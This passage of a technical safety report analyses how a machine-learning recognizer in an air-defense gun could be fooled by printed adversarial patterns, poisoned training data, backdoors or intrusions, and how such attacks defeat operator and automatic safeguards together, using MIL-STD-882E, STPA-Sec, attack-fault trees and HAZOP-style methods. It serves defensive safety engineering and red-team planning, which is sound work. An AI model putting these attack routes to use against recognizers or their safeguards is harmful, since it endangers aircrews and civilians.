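| "Hostile" labels needed | Helicopter labeled hostile, no attack | Helicopter labeled hostile, attack | Enemy drone missed |
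|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 46% | Nearly 100% | Almost never |
| 6 of 12 | 0.001% | 84% | 0.005% |
| 10 of 12 | Less than 1 in 100 billion | 8% | 11% |

Requiring six labels nearly eliminates the accidental error but does little against the attack. Requiring ten works much better against the attack, but the gun then misses one drone in nine. Someone who tested only for accidents would have no reason to require more than six.

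The figure of 1 in 100 billion isn't credible, because it assumes that errors in different frames are independent. If the sun is behind the helicopter in one frame, it will probably be there in the next. In the extreme case, the recognizer gets either all 12 frames right or all 12 wrong. A 5% error rate per frame would then mean a 5% error rate per helicopter, and the attack would succeed 60% of the time, whichever rule in the table was used. A printed pattern stays on the helicopter throughout its flight, so an attacker has a good chance of causing this kind of repeated error.

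Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He uses the formula to set requirements, which he says engineers must verify with realistic image sequences. He leaves the model's robustness to altered or abnormal inputs for future work. His method shows how to connect a model's errors to a hazard, but tests are still needed to measure the error rate under attack.

A second sensor helps only if it measures what the attack falsifies. In the umbrella attack, measuring the distance directly would probably have revealed that the person wasn't moving away. The gun's radar could keep tracking a drone that a pattern hides from the camera. But if the "hostile" label comes from the camera alone, the radar will give the gun an accurate position for the wrong target. Radar would protect against H1 only if the recognizer also used it to check the label, for example by comparing the object's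 speed and size with those of a small drone.

### What a failed attack shows

If a pattern has no effect on the gun in a test, the safety engineer learns that it didn't work under those conditions. What else the engineer can conclude depends partly on the number of trials. An attack that fails in all three of three trials could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. If it fails in all ten of ten trials, the limit is 26%. Few of the driving results therefore rule out a dangerous success rate for any one combination.

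More trials would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the same attack. Repeated tests in fog help predict how a system will perform in fog later because the results don't affect the fog. An attacker, however, can find out why a pattern failed and change it, as the researchers did with the stop signs.

Why an attack failed therefore matters more than how many failed. If a pattern fooled the recognizer at long range but the gun didn't turn because the radar data conflicted with the label, the engineer can check whether the data would also conflict with the label produced by a better pattern. If the pattern never fooled the recognizer, it may have been a poor pattern, and the test provides little evidence about the gun's defenses. Smith and colleagues recommend defining the assumed attacker before testing and repeating earlier steps if the results reveal gaps. Without a record of what the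 attacker knew, "no successful attacks" could describe a week's work by experts with access to the full model or an afternoon's work with a borrowed pattern.

One successful attack is enough to show that a route to the hazard exists, but estimating how often that route works takes many trials.

### From cars to weapons

The success rates from driving research shouldn't be used to estimate how often attacks on a weapon would succeed. The tests of commercial cars assumed that the attacker had no access to the recognizer, and an army can't assume that about its enemy. Stop signs also stay in one place and look similar, while aircraft move and appear at many angles. The commercial cars faced altered signs only on sunny afternoons, but an enemy can choose the weather and the time of day.

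These researchers' method of tracing errors through a system is more useful. For the stop signs, they worked out when the car had to decide to brake and measured the detector's errors at that point. For the gun, the equivalent is the few seconds between the mount turning and the operator's decision. A recognizer that is wrong at three kilometers may be harmless if it is right by then, while one with better average accuracy could still fail during those seconds.

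DARPA has funded research closer to military use. Its GARD program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) developed defenses and shared tools for testing them. A later program, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team that can assess AI in battlefield systems. Trials of complete weapons would be far better evidence for H1 than tests on cars.

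Such trials would also need to include the operator. None of the aerial or driving experiments measured how often a person approves an action after an attack has deceived the software, so the 20% approval rate in the example has no experimental support. A program could estimate the rate by presenting crews with a mixture of real drones, ordinary helicopters and helicopters with patterns, without telling them which would come next. Some of the engagements would need to be hurried, as in the example.

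## Software control categories and level of rigor for a model under attack

Such trials could replace the invented rates for H1 with measured ones. But under MIL-STD-882E, a safety engineer can't assess software risk from severity and probability alone. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers can count failures among thousands of identical pumps, but developers usually write software for one application, so there is no comparable failure record for it.

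A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a mishap. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the armed services' software safety authorities, advises analysts to set the software's failure probability to 1 in the tree instead of estimating it, and then check whether the rest of the design still prevents the mishap.

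### From control category to required tasks

Engineers instead grade how much authority the software has over dangerous hardware and how well people or other safeguards can step in. They combine this grade, called the software control category, with the severity of the mishap to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. The last four columns show the index for each severity category.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
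|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can detect a problem and safely intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
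| 4: Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, meaning the analyses and tests that the program must carry out.

| Criticality index | Required tasks | Risk to record if tasks are missing |
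|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

If the program skips some of the tasks or never specifies them, the program manager must record a decision either to pay for the missing work or to seek formal acceptance of the risk in the last column. The index sets how thoroughly the software must be examined, not its level of risk, so an index of 1 requires the most thorough examination but doesn't make a design unacceptable. Engineers use the results of the completed tasks to judge how much risk the software still contributes.

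### The recognizer's category

Engineers assign a control category to each function, so one piece of software can have several. In H3 the recognizer's label makes the gun turn without anyone's approval, and a maintainer standing beside it may have no time to react. That function belongs in category 1 or 2. In H1 the gun can't fire until the operator approves, which suggests category 3.

Category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards as well as operator approval. Suppose the designers add two automatic checks. One uses the radar to block firing on anything too large or too fast to be a small drone. The other sends a coded radio query and blocks firing if the aircraft gives a valid friendly reply. There is then a good case for putting the recognizer in category 3. Since H1 is Catastrophic, the recognizer's index in that category is 2, and the program doesn't have to analyze the code.

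In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Navy researchers Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) argued that a program probably can't complete the code-level tasks of index 1 for a learned function. They therefore recommended aiming for category 3 for any software that could cause a catastrophic mishap, but warned that it is hard to reach because a learned function is often the only part of a system that examines the data and decides.

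Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, looked for ways to bring a person into the decision. They wrote that with human involvement the criticality is lower and "no code check is required". They also reprinted Johnson's list of causes of AI failure, which includes attacks, and asked evaluators to consider sabotage when studying how people and software work together. In their example, the user of a delivery robot can visually verify the recipient through the robot's interface. This check is of little use if an attacker controls what the interface displays.

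### When one attack defeats several safeguards

The gun's operator has the same problem. Suppose the operator's screen shows the camera image with a red box around the object and the words "hostile drone". If a pattern on a helicopter makes the recognizer choose that label, the screen shows the wrong label to the operator, who is supposed to catch the error. An intruder in the gun's computer could also replace the camera image.

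Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. Accidents can make safeguards fail together, for example when glare spoils the image for both the recognizer and the operator. An attacker can also do this to safeguards that have no parts in common. If the radar check misses 1 helicopter in 100 by chance and the radio query misses 1 in 50, both should miss the same helicopter about once in 5,000 times if their failures are independent. But an enemy who can defeat each one separately may defeat both at the same time.

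An optional appendix to the standard suggests a risk level for software defects that could contribute to a catastrophic or critical mishap, based on how many independent safeguards or human actions remain. It covers defects that appear in "normal or credible off-nominal operations", which for an air-defense gun should include enemy action. The table applies these criteria to H1.

| Cause of the wrong label | Operator | Radar check | Radio query | Safeguards left | Suggested risk level |
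|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Works | Works | Works | 3 | Low |
| Pattern on the helicopter, repeated by the screen | Misled | Works | Works | 2 | Medium |
| The same pattern, with the radio query jammed | Misled | Works | No reply, so no block | 1 | Serious |
| Intruder in the computer that runs the screen and both checks | Misled | Bypassed | Bypassed | 0 | High |

The recognizer makes the same error in every row, but the suggested level of rigor ranges from Low to High. Counting safeguards is crude, because a misled operator may still refuse most of the time. But treating that operator as a full safeguard would be worse, because it would hide how much less reliable the operator has become.

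The control category should change as well. When the screen repeats the recognizer's error, the operator isn't making a separate decision. The software then controls hazardous hardware while independent mechanisms can still intervene, which is close to the definition of category 2. If an intruder can disable those mechanisms too, the recognizer is in category 1. For a Catastrophic hazard, both categories give index 1, so the program doesn't need to decide which applies. It does need to decide for a Critical hazard, because category 1 gives index 1 and category 2 gives index 2.

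Category 3 depends on the safeguards being independent, so an attack that could make them fail together affects the category. The Department of Defense also expects engineers to reconsider the categories when they connect older software to a larger system. A safety engineer could object that the category describes a design and shouldn't depend on who might attack it. A sufficiently capable enemy can defeat any safeguard, so counting every possible attack might put all weapon software in category 1. The objection has some force, and the program does need to limit itself to attacks it considers credible. The designers could return the software to category 3 by giving the operator a plain optical sight and running the two checks on a separate computer.

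### The same mistake in the arithmetic

A program can also assume independence unintentionally by reusing a number. In the earlier calculation for H1, operators wrongly approved firing in 1 in 100 cases after an ordinary recognizer error, but in 1 in 5 after a well-timed attack. Without the two new automatic checks, which that calculation also left out, the expected number of fatal mishaps per attempt is 0.02. Reusing the ordinary approval rate would give 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.001.

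An engineer who uses the ordinary rate understates the probability of harm by a factor of 20. With 0.05 attempts per gun lifetime, the result is 0.00005 instead of 0.001, so the engineer rates the hazard as Remote with Serious risk when it should be Occasional with High risk.

Setting the software's failure probability to 1, as JS-SSA advises, doesn't correct this. It gives 1 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, still only an eighth of the figure under attack, because the analyst has assumed the worst about the recognizer but kept the optimistic assumption about the operator. If an intruder replaced the picture so convincingly that every operator approved, the figure would be 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.1, a hundred times the first estimate.

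### What code analysis can mean for trained parameters

If the recognizer has index 1, the program must analyze its code. This is demanding but well understood for ordinary software. At this level, JS-SSA requires detailed code walkthroughs and tests that achieve modified condition/decision coverage. These tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the gun may fire only if the label is hostile, the operator approves and no friendly reply arrives. Four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions permit firing. Each of the other three changes a different condition, and the gun must hold fire.

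A recognizer's code has few branches. It performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a handful of images may exercise every line. Testers could report full coverage and still know almost nothing about how the next image will be labeled. JS-SSA also asks reviewers to verify that every variable in a safety-critical module has a predefined behavior. A trained recognizer may have millions of parameters, and nobody decided in advance what any one of them should do. Nagy and colleagues ask what code analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

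The standard defines software as instructions and data together, but its tasks for index 1 refer to "code", which it doesn't define. A contractor could therefore review the program that runs the recognizer, ignore the parameters and declare the task finished. That reading is hard to defend, because the parameters determine which aircraft get the label "hostile". It is more useful to ask what analysts can examine in the program and in the parameters.

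| Part of the recognizer | What analysts can examine | Attacks they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Program that runs it | Logic, error handling and unused instructions | A hidden instruction, or an input that makes the program fail |
| Settings, such as the threshold for turning the gun | Permitted range, and who can change it | A changed setting |
| Parameter file | Whether the gun has loaded exactly the file that testers approved | Tampering after approval |
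| Training data and training program | Where each image came from and who labeled it | Some poisoned images |
| Learned behavior | Labels given to images that testers choose | Patterns similar to those the testers try |

Existing guidance covers part of this. JS-SSA's questions for code reviewers include whether file structures have enough protection and whether corrupted data could lead safety-critical software to a wrong decision. Both questions apply to a parameter file, but they don't solve H4. If the enemy poisoned the images before training, testers approved the file with the hidden failure, and the gun will correctly confirm that it has loaded the approved file.

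Learned behavior has no equivalent of a line-by-line review. If the program admits this, it should record the recognizer's contribution as High and ask the responsible official to accept it. This is honest, but it doesn't distinguish a recognizer that resists most attacks from one that any printed pattern can fool.

It also creates a bad incentive to claim category 3. A program that does so gets index 2, can finish its tasks and has no automatic High to explain, while one that admits an attack could defeat the safeguards together gets index 1 and a task it may be unable to finish. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that the safeguards are independent before they accept category 3. A list of what the safeguards share, including sensors, computers, networks, suppliers and the update route, would be a reasonable start.

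### Proposals to extend the tasks to machine learning

The most detailed published proposal comes from the Navy. Nagy and colleagues used an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages and giving one to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap. They would normally have treated package theft as a security matter, but counted it as a safety concern so that they could study the robots' image recognition. They found that engineers could assign severity, control category and index as usual, because none of these depends on whether the software is learned, but had difficulty with the tasks required afterward.

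Nagy (2022), in the talk *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, proposed fourteen tasks to fill the gap. The first three require developers to determine whether a function is AI, justify using AI for it and justify its autonomy. Most of the others concern training data and performance. For example, developers compare the features that matter most in the field with those that appear most often in the data, set aside test data before training, and tabulate which classes the model confuses.

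Nagy arranged the tasks in five levels of confidence. The highest level applies all fourteen tasks across requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. The next level omits the code stage, much as index 2 does in the standard. At the code stage, Nagy's tasks mostly concern the training data, the model's trade-off between false alarms and misses, and the hazard analysis. This partly answers the question about code analysis, because it directs effort toward what shapes the model's behavior.

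None of the fourteen tasks is adversarial testing. In the 2022 paper of the same title, Nagy wrote that adversarial machine learning "is not considered a system safety issue", although it affects confidence in a model. If attacks are a concern for a function, Nagy would have the developer supply a quantitative analysis of how the training set balances quality against vulnerability. That analysis is useful for H4, but it doesn't require anyone to attack the finished recognizer. Excluding adversarial machine learning from system safety is also hard to reconcile with H1, where an attack on the recognizer can kill a friendly crew.

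The Army's proposal is less specific. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* described plans at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command (AMCOM) to adapt its software safety process for AI, including its criteria for software's control authority and how it chooses the level of rigor. AMCOM's safety office had begun updating its regulation, AMCOM Regulation 385-17. Mutuel also recommended that safety and cybersecurity specialists work together to analyze the whole control structure. The briefing listed concerns such as the coverage of training data and the independence of training and testing models, but no adversarial tests.

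For aircraft, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warned program offices that AI functions typically fail to meet some of the usual expectations for verifying software. It advised them to consult the center's specialists early because their programs might need special architectures and tailored criteria. The two-page advisory doesn't specify the criteria or mention attacks.

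Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, presented a contractor's process that starts by setting the level of rigor. Engineers then analyze the model's role in the system, its operating conditions, its data and the model itself. They may add guardrails, which are usually ordinary software that blocks outputs outside set limits. The process also includes probing the model with hazardous inputs. This comes closer to adversarial testing than the other proposals do, but Devoid and Middendorf didn't describe anyone designing inputs to defeat the model.

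The gun's recognizer has fixed parameters between retrainings, so it should give the same image the same label every time. Devoid and Middendorf and the Air Force center both treated nondeterminism, where the same input may produce different outputs, as a central problem, but the term doesn't describe this recognizer very well. Engineers still can't predict its label for a new image. Its repeatability helps an attacker, because a pattern that works on a stolen copy of the recognizer should also work on the gun if the camera sees it the same way.

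These proposals haven't yet changed the standard. Mutuel listed AI among the topics for revision F, which still seems to be unpublished. It is unclear whether the Army has finished updating its regulation, or how many Navy programs use the fourteen tasks.

### Effort, resistance and a common measure

A broader objection is that level of rigor measures the effort put into a program, which may have little to do with how well its recognizer resists attack. Suppose two contractors complete every task for index 1, but one recognizer mislabels a patterned helicopter in 40% of attempts and the other in 5%. With the same operators, the expected harm per attempt is 0.02 for the first and 0.0025 for the second, even though both have the same index.

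The objection is weaker for ordinary software flaws. A review that finds badly protected settings or mishandled input helps prevent both accidents and intrusions. The tasks also produce evidence, and the Department of Defense wants engineers to treat insufficient evidence as risk. But a pattern can fool the recognizer even when the code has no errors. JS-SSA's robustness tests, which apply at indices 1 and 2, cover abnormal, out-of-bounds and invalid values, among other faults, but every pixel in a photograph of a patterned helicopter can be valid.

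A program could narrow the gap without waiting for a new standard. The current standard requires "in-depth safety-specific testing" at indices 1 to 3 but leaves the details open, and JS-SSA allows a program to tailor its task list if the buyer and developer both approve. The program could therefore add a task in which a red team with stated access and time attacks the recognizer, and testers measure and report how often it is wrong during the seconds when the operator decides. The same trials could show whether the operator and the automatic checks fail together.

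The program would need to repeat this task after each retraining. JS-SSA already calls for complete retesting of updated safety-significant functions at indices 1 to 3, and retraining can change parameters throughout the recognizer. Rerunning the old tests could show that earlier errors have returned, but would probably miss a new backdoor, so the red team would also have to try new attacks.

Even a measured result wouldn't make software risks comparable with hardware risks. Hegna (2019), in *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, criticized the standard for producing "incomparable measures of risk between software and hardware hazards". Hegna, a retired safety and reliability engineer, described the work as advocacy from experience, not scholarship, but the criticism is sound. If H3 is Serious because engineers expect one death per 5,000 gun lifetimes, and H1 is Serious because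 the program skipped a design analysis at index 2, the shared label doesn't show which hazard is more dangerous, and the two risks can't be added together.

Hegna would keep the existing development tasks and add a statistical test. Safety engineers would randomly sample the software's operation, require zero errors, and convert the result into an error rate with a stated level of confidence. For example, 3,000 random encounters without a wrong label would give 95% confidence that the error rate in the sampled conditions is below about 1 in 1,000. Engineers could then express the rate of accidental recognizer errors in the same units as the rate at which a safety switch sticks.

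Testing on a random sample works less well for attacks. A random sample of ordinary air traffic contains no helicopters with an enemy's pattern on them. Testers could add some, but the measured error rate would then depend on how many they added. To choose the right proportion, they would need to know how often the enemy will try the attack.

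## Methods for analyzing accidents and attacks together

A program can't grade an attack or test against it until someone notices that the attack could lead to a mishap. Safety engineers have structured methods for finding accidental causes of mishaps, and researchers have adapted many of them to include attackers. Some of these methods start from the losses people want to prevent, and others start from a single bad event or a list of the system's parts. The starting point affects which attacks analysts are likely to find.

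### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The engineer Nancy Leveson began developing System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in 2004. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) explains that analysts who use STPA treat accidents as the result of inadequate control, whether or not a component fails. The gun in the invented example can shoot down a helicopter even if every part works as designed. Perhaps nobody trained the recognizer on that type of helicopter, so it assigns the wrong label, the screen displays that label, and the operator approves the shot under the rules.

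An analysis has four steps, applied here to H1. The analysts first name the loss, which is the death of people aboard a friendly or civilian aircraft, and the hazard. In STPA a hazard is a dangerous state of the system, here a gun that is aimed at such an aircraft and free to fire. H1 as worded describes a wrong label inside the recognizer, which would be a cause of that state. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the gun must not fire on friendly or crewed aircraft.

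The analysts then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The operator sends approvals to the gun's firing software, which controls the gun. Camera and radar data come back through the recognizer and the screen. The diagram can also include groups far from the gun, such as a command post that warns the crew about expected friendly flights and the unit that retrains the recognizer. Including that unit brings H4 into the analysis, because its updates change how the gun behaves.

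In the third step, the analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. This can happen in four ways, shown here using the operator's approval as the example command.

| How the approval can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator doesn't give it when the situation requires it | A drone attacks, but false tracks fill the screen and the operator approves nothing |
| The operator gives it when it causes a hazard | The gun is aimed at a friendly helicopter |
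| The operator gives it too early, too late or out of order | The operator approves before the helicopter has had time to answer the radio query |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The approval remains in force after the drone falls, and a helicopter flies into the line of fire |

The second row is H1. In the last row, a friendly crew dies even though the recognizer labeled everything correctly. None of the five hazards listed for the gun covers this case, and an analyst who considered only the recognizer's errors could easily miss it.

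The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could arise. In an accidental scenario for H1, a helicopter approaches with a low sun behind it, and the recognizer labels it a hostile drone. The screen shows the label, and the operator, who has no other view of the sky, approves. In a hostile scenario, an enemy agent has stuck a pattern on the helicopter and chosen a day when real drones are attacking. The recognizer makes the same error, and a hurried operator approves.

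In both scenarios the operator has a false picture of what the gun is aimed at. The analysts could therefore cover both with one requirement, that the operator must have a view that doesn't depend on the recognizer. They must also consider safe commands that never take effect. For example, a broken cable or an intruder could keep an order to stop firing from reaching the gun.

### Adding attackers with STPA-Sec

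Young and Leveson extended STPA to security under the name STPA-Sec. The early steps stay largely the same, but analysts also include deliberate causes when they look for scenarios. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) used extra guide words for this step, including tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of a feedback path. For the gun, these could prompt analysts to consider a false image on the operator's screen, altered recognizer parameters and the flood of false tracks in H5.

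This approach appeals to weapon programs because the analysts don't need to know who the enemy is or how often the enemy will attack. Nobody on the program can estimate the attack rate well. The analysts instead ask what would make an approval unsafe, and then whether anyone could cause that to happen.

But analysts who look only for unsafe commands may overlook attacks that don't directly cause one. Stealing the recognizer's parameters, for example, gives the gun no command but may help with a later attack. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) criticizes STPA-Sec for supporting only safety-related security goals and for lacking guidance on identifying security concepts. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) also reports several limitations, based on a trial with a hybrid vehicle's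 battery management system. Analysts can partly compensate by listing more kinds of loss at the start. Torkildson and colleagues included loss of information alongside collision and fire in their boat study.

### The Army's use of STPA on air-launched drones

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has applied STPA to drones that an aircraft releases in flight, which the Army calls launched effects. In the office's briefing, Mutuel compared STPA's four steps with the eight elements of MIL-STD-882E. The first step provides losses and hazards in their operational context, the third the unsafe commands that lead to those hazards, and the fourth causal factors. The analysis also generates requirements and test cases.

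These results are most useful where the standard requires engineers to identify hazards, choose mitigation measures and verify them. They don't include a severity category or a probability level, so a safety engineer who finished the analysis of H1 would still have to assign both by other means before anyone could accept the risk.

The office began by listing stakeholders and asking what each could lose. The list included commanders, aircrews, drone operators, maintainers, ground forces, noncombatants and pilot instructors. It left out enemies and hackers, which makes sense because the purpose is to protect what the stakeholders value. An attacker can still appear later in the analysis as the cause of a loss. Because analysts define losses from the viewpoint of the people they want to protect, they don't have to decide whether a death still counts as a mishap when an enemy intended it.

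According to Mutuel, the work revealed missing interfaces between parts of the Army's planned family of new aircraft and produced test cases that several disciplines could use. The briefing included no count of either and no comparison with what an ordinary hazard analysis would have found. Mutuel also stressed that success depends on a team with an experienced facilitator and people from operations, maintenance, engineering and training.

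The office doesn't regard STPA as sufficient, and the briefing described analyses like it as "an avenue but not a complete solution". Mutuel warned that existing hazard analyses may suit some AI systems badly because the ways soldiers will use those systems are so flexible and uncertain.

### Attack-fault trees

Analysts can use a fault tree to calculate the probability of a system failure, which STPA does not provide. Security analysts draw similar diagrams, called attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into steps. Kumar and Stoelinga combined the two in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017).

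*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) defines a simple version of the attack-fault tree. The top of the tree is the failure of the whole system, and the leaves are accidental component failures or steps taken by an attacker. The nodes in between are gates. An AND gate passes on a failure only if everything beneath it has happened, while an OR gate needs just one of its branches.

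A simple tree for H1, without the two automatic checks, would be:

- Top event: the gun kills someone aboard a friendly aircraft (OR)
  - Accidental route (AND)
    - The recognizer mislabels an unmarked aircraft
    - The operator wrongly approves after an ordinary error
    - The firing kills someone
  - Attack route (AND)
    - An enemy attempts the pattern attack
    - The pattern deceives the recognizer
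    - The operator wrongly approves during the attack
    - The firing kills someone

The diagram has to show operator approval twice, once on each route. Operators approve far more often in the attack than after an ordinary error, and a single node shared by both routes would have only one probability.

With the invented figures used earlier, the accidental route contributes 0.005 expected fatal mishaps per gun lifetime, and the attack route contributes 0.02 for each expected attempt. The two are therefore equal at 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25 expected attempts per gun lifetime, and above that the attack route is the larger source of risk.

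| Expected attempts per gun lifetime | Accidental route | Attack route | Total | Attack's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 80% |

At 0.25 attempts per gun, a fleet of 200 guns would face 50 attempts. At that rate the total also reaches the boundary between Occasional and Probable, although the risk level for a Catastrophic hazard is High in both categories.

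Successfully preventing accidents would leave the attack as nearly all of the remaining risk, and would lower the rate of attempts at which the attack overtakes the accidental route. If better training data made the accidental route a hundred times rarer, the attack would overtake it at only 0.0025 attempts per gun lifetime, or half an attempt across the entire fleet.

### What happens at an OR gate

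Safety and security analysts calculate OR gates differently, as Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, a survey of joint methods. In a fault tree, the probability at an OR gate is the sum of the branches' probabilities minus their overlap, because either fault may happen. In an attack tree, it is the highest probability among the branches, because the attacker will choose the branch most likely to succeed.

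Suppose an enemy has one team that can make one attempt, using either the pattern, with a 0.02 chance of causing a fatal mishap, or poisoned data, with a 0.01 chance. The fault-tree rule gives 0.02 + 0.01 − (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0298. The attack-tree rule gives 0.02, which is correct here. The fault-tree rule would be correct if the enemy had two teams that each tried one method independently. An analyst therefore needs some knowledge of the enemy's resources to choose the right rule. For H1, it would be reasonable to use the attack-tree rule to combine the enemy's options and the fault-tree rule to combine the attack route with the accidental one.

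The units can also conflict. Steiner and Liggesmeyer argue that accidental events should have probabilities but that simpler ratings, such as low, medium and high, suit attacks better. They developed a way to analyze trees that contain both. Rating attacks this way avoids false precision about the enemy but, like a feasibility rating, it wouldn't reveal the crossover at 0.25 attempts.

### Independence in the tree

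Kolb and colleagues note that analysts conventionally treat all the leaves of fault trees and attack trees as statistically independent. This lets them multiply probabilities at an AND gate, but an attacker can easily make the assumption false.

Sometimes the analysts can fix this by adding another leaf. By the earlier figures, the gun's radar check and radio query both miss the same helicopter once in 5,000 times if their failures are independent. Now suppose that one computer runs both checks, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that an intruder controls it during an engagement and makes both fail. The chance that both checks fail is then about 0.0102 instead of 0.0002, or roughly 50 times as high. Analysts can account for this by drawing the shared computer as its own leaf, connected to both checks. If they leave it out, their result will be far too low even though their arithmetic is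 correct.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg examines a harder problem, in which the attacker can see which accidental faults have already occurred. In the example, a system has two components and fails if either goes down. Each component has a 0.5 probability of an accidental fault, and it goes down only if it has that fault and the attacker spends 10 units to attack it.

An attacker who must act before seeing any faults can spend 10 units for a 0.5 chance of success, or 20 units for a 0.75 chance. An attacker who sees the faults first can get the 0.75 chance by spending at most 10 units, because they can pick a component that is already faulty. Their average cost is 7.5 units, since a quarter of the time neither component has a fault and they spend nothing.

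The accidental faults in this example are still independent of each other, but the attack now depends on them. An enemy who listened for the gun's radio queries might wait for a day when they stopped to use the pattern. An analyst who multiplied the average chance of a broken radio by the average chance of an attack would underestimate how often the two coincide.

The simplest trees also leave out time and changing conditions. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, point out that attack-fault trees can't represent the state of a system. For H3, the danger from a swinging gun depends on whether maintainers are near it, so the program would probably need different trees for maintenance and combat. Other methods in Kolb and colleagues' survey can represent such states directly, but their models are more complicated.

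### Tables of failures and threats

Many engineering teams already use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list in a table how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) adds the ways someone could misuse each component.

In the method Torkildson and colleagues describe, analysts diagram how data flow through the system, then identify each component's failure modes and threat modes. They find threat modes with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They then record the effects and their severity, and estimate the probability of an attack from the system's exposure and the characteristics of the threat.

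A failure mode for the gun's parameter file might be a storage fault that changes some of the numbers. The threat mode, classed as tampering, would be an intruder replacing the file. Either could make the recognizer label helicopters as hostile, so one row links both causes to H1.

A table organized by component works less well when the danger comes from how components interact. A pattern on a helicopter, for example, misleads the operator even though the camera, the recognizer's program and the screen all work. An analyst could enter the pattern as spoofing in the recognizer's row without recording that the operator's check had become much weaker.

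*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a security-aware hazard and risk analysis method for cars. Analysts use STRIDE to find threats, then grade them in a security table kept separate from the safety analysis. Threats serious enough to endanger people then go into the car industry's usual hazard analysis.

A gun program could copy this arrangement with fairly little effort. The security team would pass the tampered parameter file to the safety engineer as a cause of H1, and would probably handle a leak of maintenance schedules itself. But the security team would have to judge which threats endanger people before the safety engineer saw them. If it treated the false tracks in H5 as a nuisance, the safety engineer might never learn that an enemy could send them just as a helicopter passed.

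### Guide words for a learned component

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) came from the chemical industry. A team of experts divides a process into parts and combines each part with guide words such as "no", "more" or "less". Combining "no" with "cooling water", for instance, prompts them to ask what happens if the water stops.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for systems with learned components. The adapted method, HILLS, has three levels: the whole system, the process that produces the model, and the inside of the model. It redefines some of HAZOP's guide words and adds "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" and "perturbed", which means that an outside attacker has altered the data.

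The entries below show how the guide words might work for the gun.

| Level | Guide word and subject | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No radar data | The gun relies on the camera alone |
| Producing the model | Wrong label | Tired staff mislabel field images |
| Producing the model | Perturbed field images | An enemy slips poisoned images into the batch |
| Inside the model | Wrong feature extraction | The recognizer relies on the background instead of the aircraft's shape |

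The second and third rows show the accidental and hostile routes to H4. Qi and colleagues would call the accidental one a latent hazard, because an error in producing the model can't injure anyone until it affects the physical system. They classify poisoning as a security threat. With these terms, a program could keep H4 in its records without arguing that a hidden failure in a file is a hazard in the same sense as a swinging gun.

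They tried the method on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a learned object detector to find its dock. Britain's defense science laboratory partly funded the work. At the system level, they found that losing camera data could lead to an erratic path. At the model-production level, they identified labeling mistakes, poisoned data and backdoors as risks, and suggested possible remedies such as checking where data came from.

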